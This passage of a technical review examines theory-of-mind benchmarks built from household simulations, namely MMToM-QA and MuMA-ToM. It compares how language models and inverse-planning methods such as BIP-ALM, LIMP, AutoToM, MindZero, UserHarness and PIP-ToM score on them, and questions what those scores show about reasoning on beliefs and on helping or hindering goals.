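Even with perfect masks, the program scored only 61.2% from video alone. People scored 68.9%, and the expected score for a program using rules about the question and options was 65%. Jin and colleagues explain that the program cannot fill in information missing from the video, such as what is in a closed cupboard. People can at least guess what is inside. Poor visual recognition must have lowered GPT-4V's score, but the program's result shows that accurate recognition was not enough for a high score.

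The text-only condition gives the fairest comparison because BIP-ALM had no special visual input there. It scored 70.5% or 71.7%, against 48% for GPT-4. On false beliefs, BIP-ALM with Llama 2 scored 68% and GPT-4 scored 12%. GPT-4 had extracted the facts that BIP-ALM used, so it could find them in the text. When GPT-4 answered the same questions directly, it must have gone wrong after finding those facts. This is the strongest evidence from BIP-ALM that GPT-4's low scores reflected a problem with reasoning about the character rather than with reading.

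The text-only comparison still isn't entirely even, because the language model in BIP-ALM was trained on 20,000 examples of how these characters act, including their goals and beliefs. The rules allowed this, but GPT-4 had no such training, and Video-LLaMA 2's training left out goals and beliefs. A closer comparison would have been to train a language model on the same 20,000 examples and ask it the questions directly, without the formula.

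BIP-ALM also relies on the same assumptions as the test. The program that wrote the questions used the planner to decide which goals and beliefs fit the behaviour, and BIP-ALM does much the same thing with a language model trained to imitate that planner. BIP-ALM's success on the test therefore can't show that the planner is a good model of people. Most people agreed with the official answers, which provides some independent support for the planner. But many methods could give those answers, including the simple rules, so BIP-ALM's success doesn't show that people or other AI models use inverse planning.

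### What the program cannot do

Jin and colleagues also report that the language model occasionally fails at planning, which makes its action probabilities wrong. They tested the program only on people looking for objects at home and mention emotions and more complex scenes as future work.

Other researchers point out that the program's designers had to specify much of it by hand. It can compare two hypotheses about where an object is or which object someone wants, but the question has to supply them. Chen and colleagues note that it can't answer open questions, such as "What is she looking for?", in its current form. *MuMA-ToM* adds that the program handles only one person at a time and needs a language model fine-tuned on its symbolic notation. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later had a language model choose which mental states to consider, because BIP-ALM's fixed structure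 could handle only a few kinds of problem.

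## Two people, with the evidence split between video and words: MuMA-ToM, August 2024

*MuMA-ToM* criticises MMToM-QA for covering the whole search in both its text and its video. Its own test, released in August 2024, describes part of each event in words and shows the rest in video, to make it clearer what a model has to take from each.

MuMA-ToM (Multi-modal Multi-Agent Theory of Mind) also adds a second character. A viewer has to consider whether one person wants to help the other, hinder them or do something unrelated, and whether the first understands what the second wants.

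### How the evidence is split

The test has 225 episodes, made with VirtualHome. In 150 of them, the characters talk. For example, Kevin asks where a magazine might be, and Jessica says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The model gets this exchange as text, but only the video shows where Kevin goes and what he finds.

Nobody speaks in the other 75 episodes. The text describes one half of the event and the video shows the other half, in either order. In one episode, the text says that David took a book to the bedroom and put it on the desk, and the video shows Sarah moving it to a coffee table.

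Unlike MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM has no written list of what every container holds, so a model can't just read that there is no magazine in the cabinet. The material is also much shorter, with text averaging 136 tokens, compared with 1,595 in MMToM-QA, and videos lasting about 36 seconds. The researchers wanted to test reasoning about minds without also testing whether a model could find a fact in a long document.

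When the characters talk, their words also appear as captions in the video. The video therefore contains all the evidence, including what Kevin found, which the text leaves out.

### Three things to infer, each depending on the others

MuMA-ToM has 900 questions with three options each, so random guessing would score about 33%. A third of the questions ask what a character believes about the apartment, a third ask about her social goal (helping, hindering or acting independently), and a third ask what she believes the other person's goal is.

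Researchers had treated helping and hindering as goals that an observer can infer long before this test. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, defined both in 2009 with one formula:

*Rⱼ* = *ρ* × E[*Rᵢ*] − *c*

Here *Rⱼ* is how much character *j* values a situation, E[*Rᵢ*] is how much she expects the other character, *i*, to value it, and *c* is the cost of her action. She helps him if *ρ* is positive, because she gains when he does, and hinders him if it is negative, because she gains when he loses. An inverse-planning program based on this formula predicted how 20 adults would interpret short maze videos. Its predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

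The characters in the maze knew where everything was, but people in an apartment may not, and someone who tries to help but is mistaken can act exactly like someone who hinders. Suppose Kevin follows Jessica's directions and finds no magazine. She misled him on purpose if she knew what was in the cabinet, but she was trying to help if she thought the magazine was there. Liao and colleagues use the same scene to illustrate that one remark can support opposite conclusions about the speaker, depending on what she believes.

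An example with invented figures shows how much the assumption matters. There are 400 Jessicas, 100 for each combination of social goal and belief, and all of them know that Kevin wants the magazine.

| What Jessica is trying to do | Does she think the magazine is in the cabinet? | Jessicas out of 100 who name the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Yes | 90 |
| Help | No | 5 |
| Hinder | Yes | 5 |
| Hinder | No | 30 |

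The last figure is only 30 because someone who wants to mislead Kevin can choose from several wrong places. In all, 130 Jessicas name the cabinet, and 35 of them (27%) are hindering him. If an observer learns that Jessica thought the magazine wasn't there, the probability that she is hindering Kevin rises to 30 out of 35, or 86%. If she thought it was there, the probability falls to 5%.

The question therefore includes the phrase "assuming that Jessica knows what is inside the cabinet". Kevin searches it and finds no magazine, so she must have thought there was none, and the right answer is that she was trying to stop him from finding a magazine. If he had found one, the right answer would have been the opposite.

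Belief questions state the social goal instead. In one episode John asks Mary where the beer is, she says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The question asks where Mary was *least* likely to believe the beer was, assuming she was trying to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table, because she would then have meant to mislead John and helped him by accident. In both episodes the question doesn't need to state what the speaker believes the other person's goal is, because he has just told her what he is looking for.

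When a question asks what one character thinks the other wants, each option includes a social goal. These are the options for Sarah, who moved David's book from the desk to the coffee table:

- She believed he had put the book where he wanted it, and moved it to help him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it to hinder him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it to help him.

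The right answer is that she believed David wanted it on the coffee table and was trying to help, even though he may have wanted it on the desk.

### Do the questions need both sources?

Jessica's question requires a model to combine the conversation, which shows what Kevin wants and what she told him, with the video, which shows what he found.

The question about Mary can be answered without the video. *MuMA-ToM* lists John's success among the things a model has to understand, but the answer depends only on what Mary said and on the supposition that she was hindering him. It would be the same if he had found nothing on the coffee table.

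A program may be able to answer such questions even more easily, by picking the place named in the conversation. If the other belief questions also offer three places, one of which the speaker named, that place should always be the right answer, because it is the most likely belief of someone who is helping and the least likely belief of someone who is hindering. The two remaining places are about equally likely, so neither can be the only right answer.

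A careful reader could answer the question about Sarah without seeing the text or the video, because two of the options contradict themselves. One describes moving a book away from where David wants it as helping him, and the other describes moving it to where he wants it as hindering him.

These deductions rest on the published examples, and the full set may contain exceptions. The researchers could have checked by withholding the text or the video, as Jin and colleagues did, but they published no such scores. Chen and colleagues praise MuMA-ToM for separating the information in the two sources. It does so more clearly than MMToM-QA, but that doesn't guarantee every question requires both.

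### How the characters decide what to say

The planner that controls the characters comes from work on helpful robots. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, designed a household assistant that speaks only when it has something useful to say. GOMA stands for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment. The assistant predicts what a person will do next, then predicts what she would do if she knew some further fact, and calculates

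*value of telling her* = KL(*her plan if she knew* ‖ *her plan now*) − *C*

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *C* is the penalty for speaking. If a woman who needs a plate is opening the fridge, and the assistant knows that the plates are on the coffee table, telling her would change her plan, so the value of telling her is high. If she needed only a glass, telling her would not change her plan, and its value would be −*C*, below the zero for saying nothing. The assistant calculates the value of asking a question in a similar way and chooses the option with the highest value.

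To set up a scene in MuMA-ToM, a program first picks one of four apartments and gives the characters starting positions, goals and initial beliefs. These beliefs may be true, false or evenly spread over all the possible places. The program also decides whether the characters will help each other, hinder each other or act independently. MuMA-ToM uses a simpler rule for conversation. If both characters are in the same room and one is too unsure where his object is, he asks the other.

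The program measures his uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability he gives to each place. Four equally likely places give an entropy of 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. If the entropy is above a set threshold, he asks the other character. She answers according to her own belief if she wants to help, and contradicts that belief if she wants to hinder him. A character who has a false belief and wants to hinder can therefore tell the truth by accident, as Mary does in the question about the beer. After hearing the answer, he updates his belief and continues searching.

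A Monte Carlo tree search planner chooses the physical actions. GPT-4o turns stock sentences such as "Where is X?" into ordinary speech, writes the descriptions and fills in the question templates.

For the silent episodes, the program gives the two characters different destinations for the same object and makes sure there is only one such object. Sarah may therefore have moved David's book because she wanted it on the coffee table herself, but that isn't among the options. As in MMToM-QA, the official answer may differ from what the simulator recorded.

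MuMA-ToM cites the 2020 ratings of VirtualHome characters as evidence that the activities look human. But those raters judged characters doing chores by themselves, and the 12 people who tried GOMA worked with an assistant that was always helpful. Neither study checked whether people find the simulated hindering realistic.

### People and models in 2024

Eighteen people answered a random sample of 90 questions, with three people per question. They were right 93.5% of the time, and the majority chose the official answer on all but one question (98.9%). People agreed about what the scenes and assumptions implied, regardless of what the simulator had recorded.

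The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LIMP is an inverse-planning program that the researchers built for this test. The other models are general-purpose multimodal models from 2024 and are now long out of date.

| Question type | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA 1.6 34B | GPT-4o | LIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 98.9 | 78.9 | 93.6 | 67.9 | 93.4 |
| Social goal | 94.4 | 43.9 | 37.2 | 39.6 | 67.7 |
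| Belief about the other's goal | 87.1 | 46.9 | 27.5 | 44.4 | 68.7 |
| Overall | 93.5 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 76.6 |

BIP-ALM, which has no way to represent a social goal, scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing.

These models were given far more of each video than GPT-4V was in MMToM-QA. Gemini received the whole video, and GPT-4o received one frame every two seconds, or 15 to 30 in all. An action could still fall between frames, but too few frames can't be the main reason for the low scores.

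LLaVA had the oddest scores, doing almost as well as people on beliefs but close to guessing on social goals, where chance would give between about 28% and 39%. It scored slightly below chance on questions about one person's beliefs about the other's goal. A model that had learned to reason about Mary's belief should have had some success with Jessica's social goal, since both require connecting what a person says with what she believes and wants. A tendency to choose the place mentioned in the conversation would explain the difference.

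In the questions about social goals, the researchers made cooperative and hostile behaviour equally common among the correct answers, so a model that treated every speaker as helpful should have scored about 50%. The best of the eight multimodal models scored 45.6%.

Asking the models to think step by step made little difference or lowered their scores. GPT-4o fell from 50.6% to 45.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 56.4% to 54.5%. The researchers also trained a smaller model, VideoLLaMA 2, to describe the actions in their 1,030 extra videos, which have no questions. Its score dropped from 51.1% to 37.3%, and with further training it could no longer answer with A, B or C. The researchers suggest that common ways of training such models don't improve theory of mind. A narrower explanation is that training on video descriptions made this model worse at answering questions of any kind.

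### The trouble with hindering

*MuMA-ToM* reports that most models could answer belief questions that assumed a character was helping, but consistently struggled with those that assumed she was hindering. They had even more trouble recognising hostile behaviour in the other two types of question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanations show one way this happened. In one episode, Jessica directs Michael to a fridge for beer. There is no beer in the fridge, and the question's premise is that she knows this. When asked which social goal was least likely, Gemini chose hindering, but the right answer was helping. Its explanation was that Jessica had given Michael a location when he asked and had not tried to stop him from going to the kitchen, which treats any answer as help, whether or not it is true.

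The wording of the questions may account for some of the errors. In the researchers' example of a hard belief question, a model has to identify where a hindering character was *least* likely to believe something was, so it must handle both a deceptive speaker and a negative question. If belief questions about hindering always used "least likely", low scores on them wouldn't show which of the two caused the errors.

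But wording can't be the whole explanation. In another episode, Mary sends Michael to a microwave for a carrot that isn't there, and the question asks for the *most* likely social goal. Gemini again answered that she was helping. The MuMA-ToM paper attributes this to poor vision, because Gemini couldn't tell whether Michael had found the carrot. Gemini's explanation suggests that it also didn't understand that the answer depended on whether he found it. It acknowledged that it hadn't seen the rest of his search, yet still took Mary's direct reply as a sign of cooperation.

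Recognising hindering remained relatively difficult for later systems. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported that their method with GPT-4o scored 84% on social goals and 97% on each of the other two question types.

### LIMP: asking how likely a lie would be

LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) works on the same principle as BIP-ALM, but it handles two characters and uses ordinary language instead of symbols. It has three stages.

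First, Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what each character does in the video. When it can't identify an object, it writes something like "grabs some object". GPT-4o then combines this list with the text and fills in the gaps. If the text is about juice, the unknown object is probably juice. GPT-4o also infers the scene at the start of the episode from what happens later. For example, if someone takes a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been there.

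GPT-4o next turns each answer option into a hypothesis, *H*, that specifies the character's belief, her social goal and what she thinks the other person wants. The program then compares the hypotheses using

*P(H | everything observed)* ∝ *P(H)* × ∏ *π(aₜ | past, s₀, H)* × ∏ *π(uₜ | past, s₀, H)*

In this formula, *aₜ* is what the character does at step *t*, *uₜ* is what she says, *s₀* is the initial state of the apartment, and "past" means everything both characters have already done and said. ∝ means "proportional to". Each *π* is an estimate of how well an action or remark fits the hypothesis, and the program multiplies these estimates over the whole episode.

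GPT-4o produces the estimates. It reads the hypothesis and the events so far and answers whether the next action or remark is likely or unlikely, and the program uses the probability it gives to "likely". This probability measures how plausible the remark is, rather than how often someone would make it. In the invented example, only 30 of the 100 hindering Jessicas who think the magazine is elsewhere name the cabinet, but GPT-4o could reasonably give "likely" a high probability for that lie.

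In a published example, a character puts a potato in the fridge and then says, "I found a potato inside fridge." GPT-4o rates this statement as unlikely if she wants to hinder the other person, since it is true and useful. The researchers think LIMP succeeds because a language model is better at predicting what a liar would say, given her belief and goal, than at recognising that someone has lied.

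### Separating seeing from reasoning

LIMP scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o alone. The gain could come from better descriptions of the video or from better reasoning, and the researchers ran some tests that help to separate the two.

Combining the video with the text raised the accuracy of the action descriptions from 54.4% to 86.6%, judged by how close their meaning was to the true actions. Gemini alone had therefore got nearly half of the actions wrong or incomplete, which is a serious visual weakness.

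Correcting that weakness did little for a model that answered the questions directly, however.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with video frames and text | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o with the true actions | 53.2 |
| LIMP without inverse planning | 55.3 |
| LIMP | 76.6 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B estimating the probabilities | 33.0 |

When GPT-4o received the true actions instead of having to recognise them, its score rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Adding inverse planning raised LIMP's score by 21 points. This suggests that GPT-4o's main difficulty in 2024 was drawing conclusions about the characters from what they did and said. But inverse planning wasn't enough by itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, LIMP did no better than guessing, and the researchers report that this model didn't understand the concept of hindering.

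GPT-4o's 53.2% also depends on how it received the facts. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later raised its score to 79.6% by having it first convert the events into a formal list of actions. A model given the true actions may still have to work out where everything is and who knows about it, so some of its apparent weakness in reasoning about minds may be trouble keeping track of events.

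These tests also don't show that vision was unimportant. In one episode, Sarah tells Michael that there is wine in a bathroom cabinet. Gemini wrongly reported that he took wine out of it. That error reversed LIMP's answer, because LIMP concluded that the wine had been there and that Sarah, who was supposed to know what the cabinet held, had been helping him. GPT-4o on its own might have called Sarah helpful whatever it saw, so better vision could make little difference until its reasoning improved.

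The researchers didn't report LIMP's score when given the true actions, so we can't tell how much its remaining visual mistakes lowered its score. They also didn't report its score without the step that combines video and text, so we don't know how many more questions it answered correctly because its action accuracy rose. If many of the belief questions can be answered without the video, as Mary's question suggests, the overall scores understate how much vision matters for the questions that need it.

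These results make it harder to interpret a gap between text and video scores. A model that does better with text may have missed something in the video, or the text may have made the reasoning easier by picking out the relevant facts. If a model does equally badly with both, as GPT-4o nearly did here, its vision may still be poor, but mistakes in reasoning may be hiding the effect.

### Limits of the test and of LIMP

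*MuMA-ToM* acknowledges that its test covers only two people at home, three social goals and simulated behaviour, and describes plans to add larger groups, other settings and videos of real people. Chen and colleagues see the reliance on homes and synthetic video as the main weakness of multimodal tests of this kind. They also want models tested as participants rather than observers.

LIMP doesn't explicitly work out what one character thinks the other believes about the apartment. GPT-4o has to infer this from the full list of past actions and remarks, which takes a lot of computation in longer episodes. LIMP also stops at two levels of reasoning, so it can infer what Jessica thinks Kevin wants, but not what Kevin thinks Jessica thinks he wants. Its results may be hard to reproduce exactly, because the *MuMA-ToM* code repository specifies the web version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for describing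 the videos, on the grounds that it was more capable than the API version.

The released data also include a written account of every episode, which GPT-4o produced from the true actions and remarks. A language model given these accounts can attempt all 900 questions without the videos.

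## Near-perfect scores from written event records, 2025 and 2026

By October 2026, two methods had passed the 2024 human scores on both MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Both worked from text instead of directly from the videos. One used a text version of each episode. The other used an event record, a written list of states, actions and remarks that a program extracts from the video and text before any reasoning about minds begins.

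Several kinds of method raised the scores. AutoToM automatically selects which mental states to consider. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain what a character does. *UserHarness* (May 2026) uses rules to trace what a character sees and believes. PIP-ToM (Liao and colleagues, October 2026) restricts the evidence to what the character could have perceived. ThoughtTracing, from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), has a language model write guesses about a character's mind and gives more weight to those that fit the character's actions. In PDDL-Mind, by Yi and colleagues, a language model translates the story into a formal planning language, a program runs the actions and rejects impossible ones, and the model answers from the resulting record.

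| Method | Language model | Input | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2024 | – | Video and text | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| ThoughtTracing | Gemini 3 Flash | Event record | 72.3 | – |
| AutoToM, first version | GPT-4o | Event record | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| AutoToM, as later papers list it | GPT-4o | Event record | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| MindZero | Llama 3.2 3B, after training | Event record | 77.8 | – |
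| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | Text | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| PDDL-Mind | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text | 90.9 | 88.6 |
| UserHarness, rules only | None | Text | 91.3 | 93.7 |
| UserHarness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| UserHarness | GPT-5.4 | Text | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | Event record | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | Event record | 95.5 | 94.6 |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the methods interpret video. For MMToM-QA, AutoToM reused BIP-ALM's extraction method, which relied on object masks and body poses from the simulator, and PIP-ToM used the same records as AutoToM. MuMA-ToM shows part of each event only in video, so a text-only method needs a written account of that part. UserHarness uses the outcome of each search, so it presumably used the written accounts released with the test.

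### Choosing which mental states to infer

BIP-ALM and LIMP each had a fixed list of things to infer. AutoToM, presented by Zhang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, makes a new list for each question. A language model identifies the character's actions and, considering only the latest step of the episode, proposes the smallest set of mental states that might be enough to answer. It suggests a few possible values for each state, and the program drops the unlikely ones. The language model then estimates the probabilities for inverse planning, and the program combines them into a probability for each answer.

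If the result is too uncertain, the program adds the mental state that helps most. If none helps enough, it goes back one step in the episode and tries again. It judges each attempt by

*U* = −*H* − *α* × *n*

where *H* is the entropy of the answer probabilities, *n* is the number of mental states in the model and *α* is a small penalty for each one. The program stops when *U* reaches a set threshold.

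Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a BigToM story about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles the roses, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first attempt uses what she saw and believes but leaves out what she does. The story doesn't make clear whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets 50%. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.693. The penalty is 0.04, so *U* is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693. The program therefore adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would probably not use roses she thought were damaged, so her action suggests that she believes they are fresh.

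The threshold isn't demanding. With a penalty of 0.04, the program would accept an answer once its probability reached about 64%.

AutoToM offers a cleaner comparison than BIP-ALM did. Every method received the same event record, so better vision can't explain the gains. GPT-4o scored 44.0% on MMToM-QA when asked directly and 75.5% as part of AutoToM. On MuMA-ToM, its score rose from 63.6% to 81.4%. When the researchers specified the mental states by hand, the scores were 79.8% and 84.0%, so letting the program choose them lowered the scores only slightly. Giving the program every step of the episode took more computing and lowered accuracy across the five tests they used, perhaps because the extra steps were distracting.

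Later papers list AutoToM at 83.0% on MMToM-QA, presumably from a revised version. Liao and colleagues break this down into 96.7% on beliefs and 69.3% on goals.

### Training a small model to explain actions

AutoToM calls a language model many times for each question, which is too slow for a household helper that has to revise its guess after every action. MindZero moves the slow part into training. A small model reads what a character has done so far and proposes several hypotheses about her mind, with a probability for each. Its reward is

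*R* = Σ *qᵢ* [log *P*(actions | *mᵢ*) + log *P*(*mᵢ*)] − Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

Here *mᵢ* is a hypothesis and *qᵢ* is the probability the small model gives it. *P*(actions | *mᵢ*) is how likely the character's actions would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*mᵢ*) is how plausible the hypothesis was before considering those actions. In the household experiments, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both. The last term is the entropy of the small model's probabilities, which rewards it for spreading probability across several hypotheses.

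The woman who walks to the cupboard wants either a cupcake or a wine glass. In this example, which uses invented figures, both are equally likely at first, and she would go to the cupboard 90% of the time if she wanted the cupcake and 10% if she wanted the glass.

| Probability the small model gives the cupcake | Reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.20 |
| 90% | −0.69 |
| 100% | −0.80 |

The reward is highest at 90%, the answer inverse planning would give. The small model can therefore learn to imitate inverse planning without anyone telling it what the woman wanted.

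For the question-answering experiment, the researchers turned 953 of MMToM-QA's extra episodes into 4,866 two-option exercises. Training raised the test score of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, from 34.8% to 77.8%. Two other small models rose from 41.3% to 76.2% and from 42.8% to 72.7%. Qwen3-235B, which had supplied the rewards, scored 54.5% when asked directly, so it was evidently better at judging whether an action fitted a goal than at answering the questions.

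AutoToM scored 67.5% with Qwen3-235B and used almost 90 times as much computation per question as the trained 3-billion-parameter model. But it scored 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, so *MindZero*'s claim to beat every method that reasons at length during the test holds only for methods using open models.

The training used no correct answers, so it met the zero-shot rule, but its exercises closely resemble the test. Each goal exercise pairs an object the character has seen with one she hasn't, and in most of the test's goal questions the right answer is an object she hasn't seen. The reward usually favours the unseen object too, because a character who wants something takes it when she finds it. A model could therefore have learned to pick the unseen object and done well on the test without weighing any probabilities.

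### Using the inferences to help someone

MindZero was also tested on Online Watch-And-Help, a task without answer options. In this version of the 2020 test with Alice and Bob, a helper watches a character do a chore, keeps updating its guesses about her goal, and fetches things for her. The helper is scored on speedup, which is the number of steps she needs alone divided by the number she needs with help, minus one. Cutting a chore from 120 steps to 100 is a speedup of 20%.

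| Model guessing the goal | Speedup before training | Speedup after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | – |

The three small models were trained separately for each task. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest on MMToM-QA but was the worst helper, while Qwen3-4B scored lowest but was the best helper. The researchers attribute the Llama model's poor result as a helper to its preparation. It couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so they first trained it on examples from Llama 3.1 8B, and it seems to have learned their low quality along with the format. Even so, a good score on two-option questions didn't guarantee useful help.

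Qwen3-4B's speedup fell to 10.3% when it had to commit to a single guess instead of keeping several hypotheses. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell to 5.2% because the model became overconfident in one goal too early. MMToM-QA can't detect this kind of overconfidence.

The researchers tested on only 16 episodes, running each three times. They write that training and testing used different apartments, but their appendix lists one apartment under both.

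Twelve students also did four chores each in the simulator. The trained Qwen3-4B (MindZero) sped them up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between MindZero and Gemini wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), but a study of 12 people could have detected only a large gap. The speedup is still better evidence of practical value than a test score, because the students' actions determined whether a guess was useful.

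### How much of UserHarness is rules?

A model usually reads the whole story, while the character knows only part of it. *UserHarness* therefore works through the story in a fixed order. It records the state of the apartment, selects what the character could observe, updates her belief from those observations alone, and then considers what someone with her goal and belief would do. It rejects any answer option that contradicts the result, such as the option that Mary wants the chips she left in the cabinet.

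A language model helps translate the story and checks the reasoning, but it answers by itself only if the rules produce no conclusion. When the researchers let models overrule the rules freely, accuracy fell for every model they tried, because many of the rejected conclusions were correct.

According to the appendix, each test has its own rules. In MMToM-QA, a person who searches a container and moves on is not looking for anything that was in it. In MuMA-ToM, directing someone to the object he wants counts as helping, and directing him away from it counts as hindering. This rule reverses if the question asks for the least likely option.

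The MuMA-ToM rule relies on the questions' assumption that the speaker knows what is in the container. If the speaker could be wrong about the contents, the rule would treat an honest mistake as hindering.

The researchers also refined the rules by looking at the test's stories, questions and options, but not the correct answers. Looking at this material can reveal a lot when a program wrote the questions from a few templates. They also measured how well the rules perform without any language model, and the table compares this with three ways of using Qwen3-32B, an open model. With the "ledger" prompt, the model is told to track observations, beliefs and goals in its own words.

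| Test | Asked directly | Ledger prompt | Rules only | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 37.5 | 47.0 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 60.4 | 36.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| BigToM | 88.5 | 96.5 | 6.8 | 95.4 |

The rules account for most of the score on both household tests. On MMToM-QA, the rules alone scored 91.3%, close to what you would expect from the answer patterns in the test's question types. The language model added 6.7 points, or 40 questions, on MMToM-QA and about two points on MuMA-ToM.

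*UserHarness* defends the separate rules as a way to fit differently written tests to one method, and argues that BigToM shows the rules aren't enough. The rules do fail on BigToM's varied stories, but all eight models that the researchers tested with both UserHarness and the ledger prompt scored higher on BigToM with the ledger prompt. Some of that prompt's instructions, such as the one about what a person does after an obstacle disappears, also seem to have been written with BigToM in mind, and the prompt did poorly on the household tests.

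The gains across many models don't remove the concern. On MMToM-QA, UserHarness scored 96.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of 11 questions. If the models were doing most of the reasoning, a much stronger one should have gained more. We would expect such a small difference if the rules had already answered nearly every question. This is good evidence that the method is reliable on this test, but only weak evidence that any of the models can infer beliefs.

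People scored 82.5% on MMToM-QA from the text alone, so a method that scores 98.5% from text is probably relying on regularities in the questions that people didn't use. *UserHarness* warns that tests like these may overestimate models' theory of mind.

### Keeping to what a character could perceive

PIP-ToM builds on the kind of inverse planning AutoToM uses. It keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard, and notes how the character learned each thing. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, the program adds her statement to his record but doesn't treat it as fact.

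The program then checks which stored evidence bears on each answer option and adjusts the scores from inverse planning. It multiplies a score by more than 1 for supporting evidence and by less than 1 for contrary evidence, and leaves it unchanged if the evidence is missing or unclear. No score can rise above 1. For evidence from behaviour, the multipliers range from about 0.34 to 1.75. If two goals started with scores of 0.5 and one received the highest multiplier and the other the lowest, their scores would become 0.875 and 0.17, and the favoured goal would have a probability of 84%.

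With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM scored 99.7% on MMToM-QA's belief questions and 90.3% on its goal questions. When Liao and colleagues removed the separate stores, so that the program used the whole episode as evidence, the belief score fell by two points and the goal score fell to 76.0%. Removing the adjustments lowered the goal score to 70.5%, close to AutoToM's. On MuMA-ToM's questions about helping and hindering, the separate stores made no difference, but the adjustments, which compare what a speaker said with what she believed, raised the score from 67.7% to 84.3%.

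Another of their experiments suggests that most of the belief questions can be answered without inverse planning. They tested a version of their method that matches the answer options against the stored evidence and runs inverse planning only if matching gives no result. Matching answered 290 of the 300 belief questions on MMToM-QA, all correctly. It answered 185 of the goal questions but got only 66% of those right, compared with 88% for the full method.

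MMToM-QA has no pairs of questions about the same search in which only the character's knowledge differs, so Liao and colleagues built a test with a similar comparison. They adapted 50 written stories from Hi-ToM, a set about people who move objects and talk to each other. In each story, a character sees an object in one place, and someone then moves it to one of two other places. Each story has four versions because the object can go to either place and the character may or may not see the move. Each version has one question about where the object is and one about where the character thinks it is.

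| Method, all with GPT-4o | Real location | Character's belief | Belief right in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 100% | 57.0% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 100% | 61.0% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

On the 100 questions where the character didn't see the object being moved, the separate stores raised PIP-ToM's accuracy on her belief from 22% to 99%. Without them, the program gave the object's real location in all 78 of its wrong answers. The 22% comes from a deliberately weakened version of PIP-ToM and isn't GPT-4o's own score.

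This is a better check on belief reasoning than a slightly higher score on MMToM-QA, because no single answer pattern fits all four versions. But it uses written stories, and every method received a complete and accurate list of events. PIP-ToM's design also closely fits the test, since its filter removes exactly the moves that a character didn't see. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on event records that contain mistakes, and that it too depends on task-specific rules. A program that works from real video would first have to determine who could see what, which is easy in the simulator.

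### Asking a model directly

These results are on MMToM-QA. Most of the methods add substantial components to a language model, and scores without them vary so much between papers that it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

| Model | Tested by | Input | Belief | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | Event record | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
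| GPT-4o | Yi and colleagues | Text | 85.3 | 43.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yi and colleagues | Text | 93.3 | 51.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | *UserHarness* | Text | – | – | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | Event record | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Liao and colleagues | Event record | 96.0 | 57.0 | 76.5 |

Yi and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step. The overall scores given here for their tests are averages of the belief and goal scores. The totals they reported are three points lower, apparently because they weighted the seven question types equally.

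The two results for GPT-5.4 differ by 25 points. The clearest difference between the tests is that *UserHarness* used text-only input, while Liao and colleagues used the multimodal setting, apparently in the form of an event record. The wording of the prompt can't be the reason, because both prompts tell the model to use only the given story and to finish its reasoning with a line stating the final answer.

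The missing video probably doesn't fully explain the low score either. If GPT-5.4 did equally well on goals in both experiments, its belief score in *UserHarness* would have been about 48%, half the score Liao and colleagues found. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, scored 93% on belief questions from text, and even GPT-4o scored 85%.

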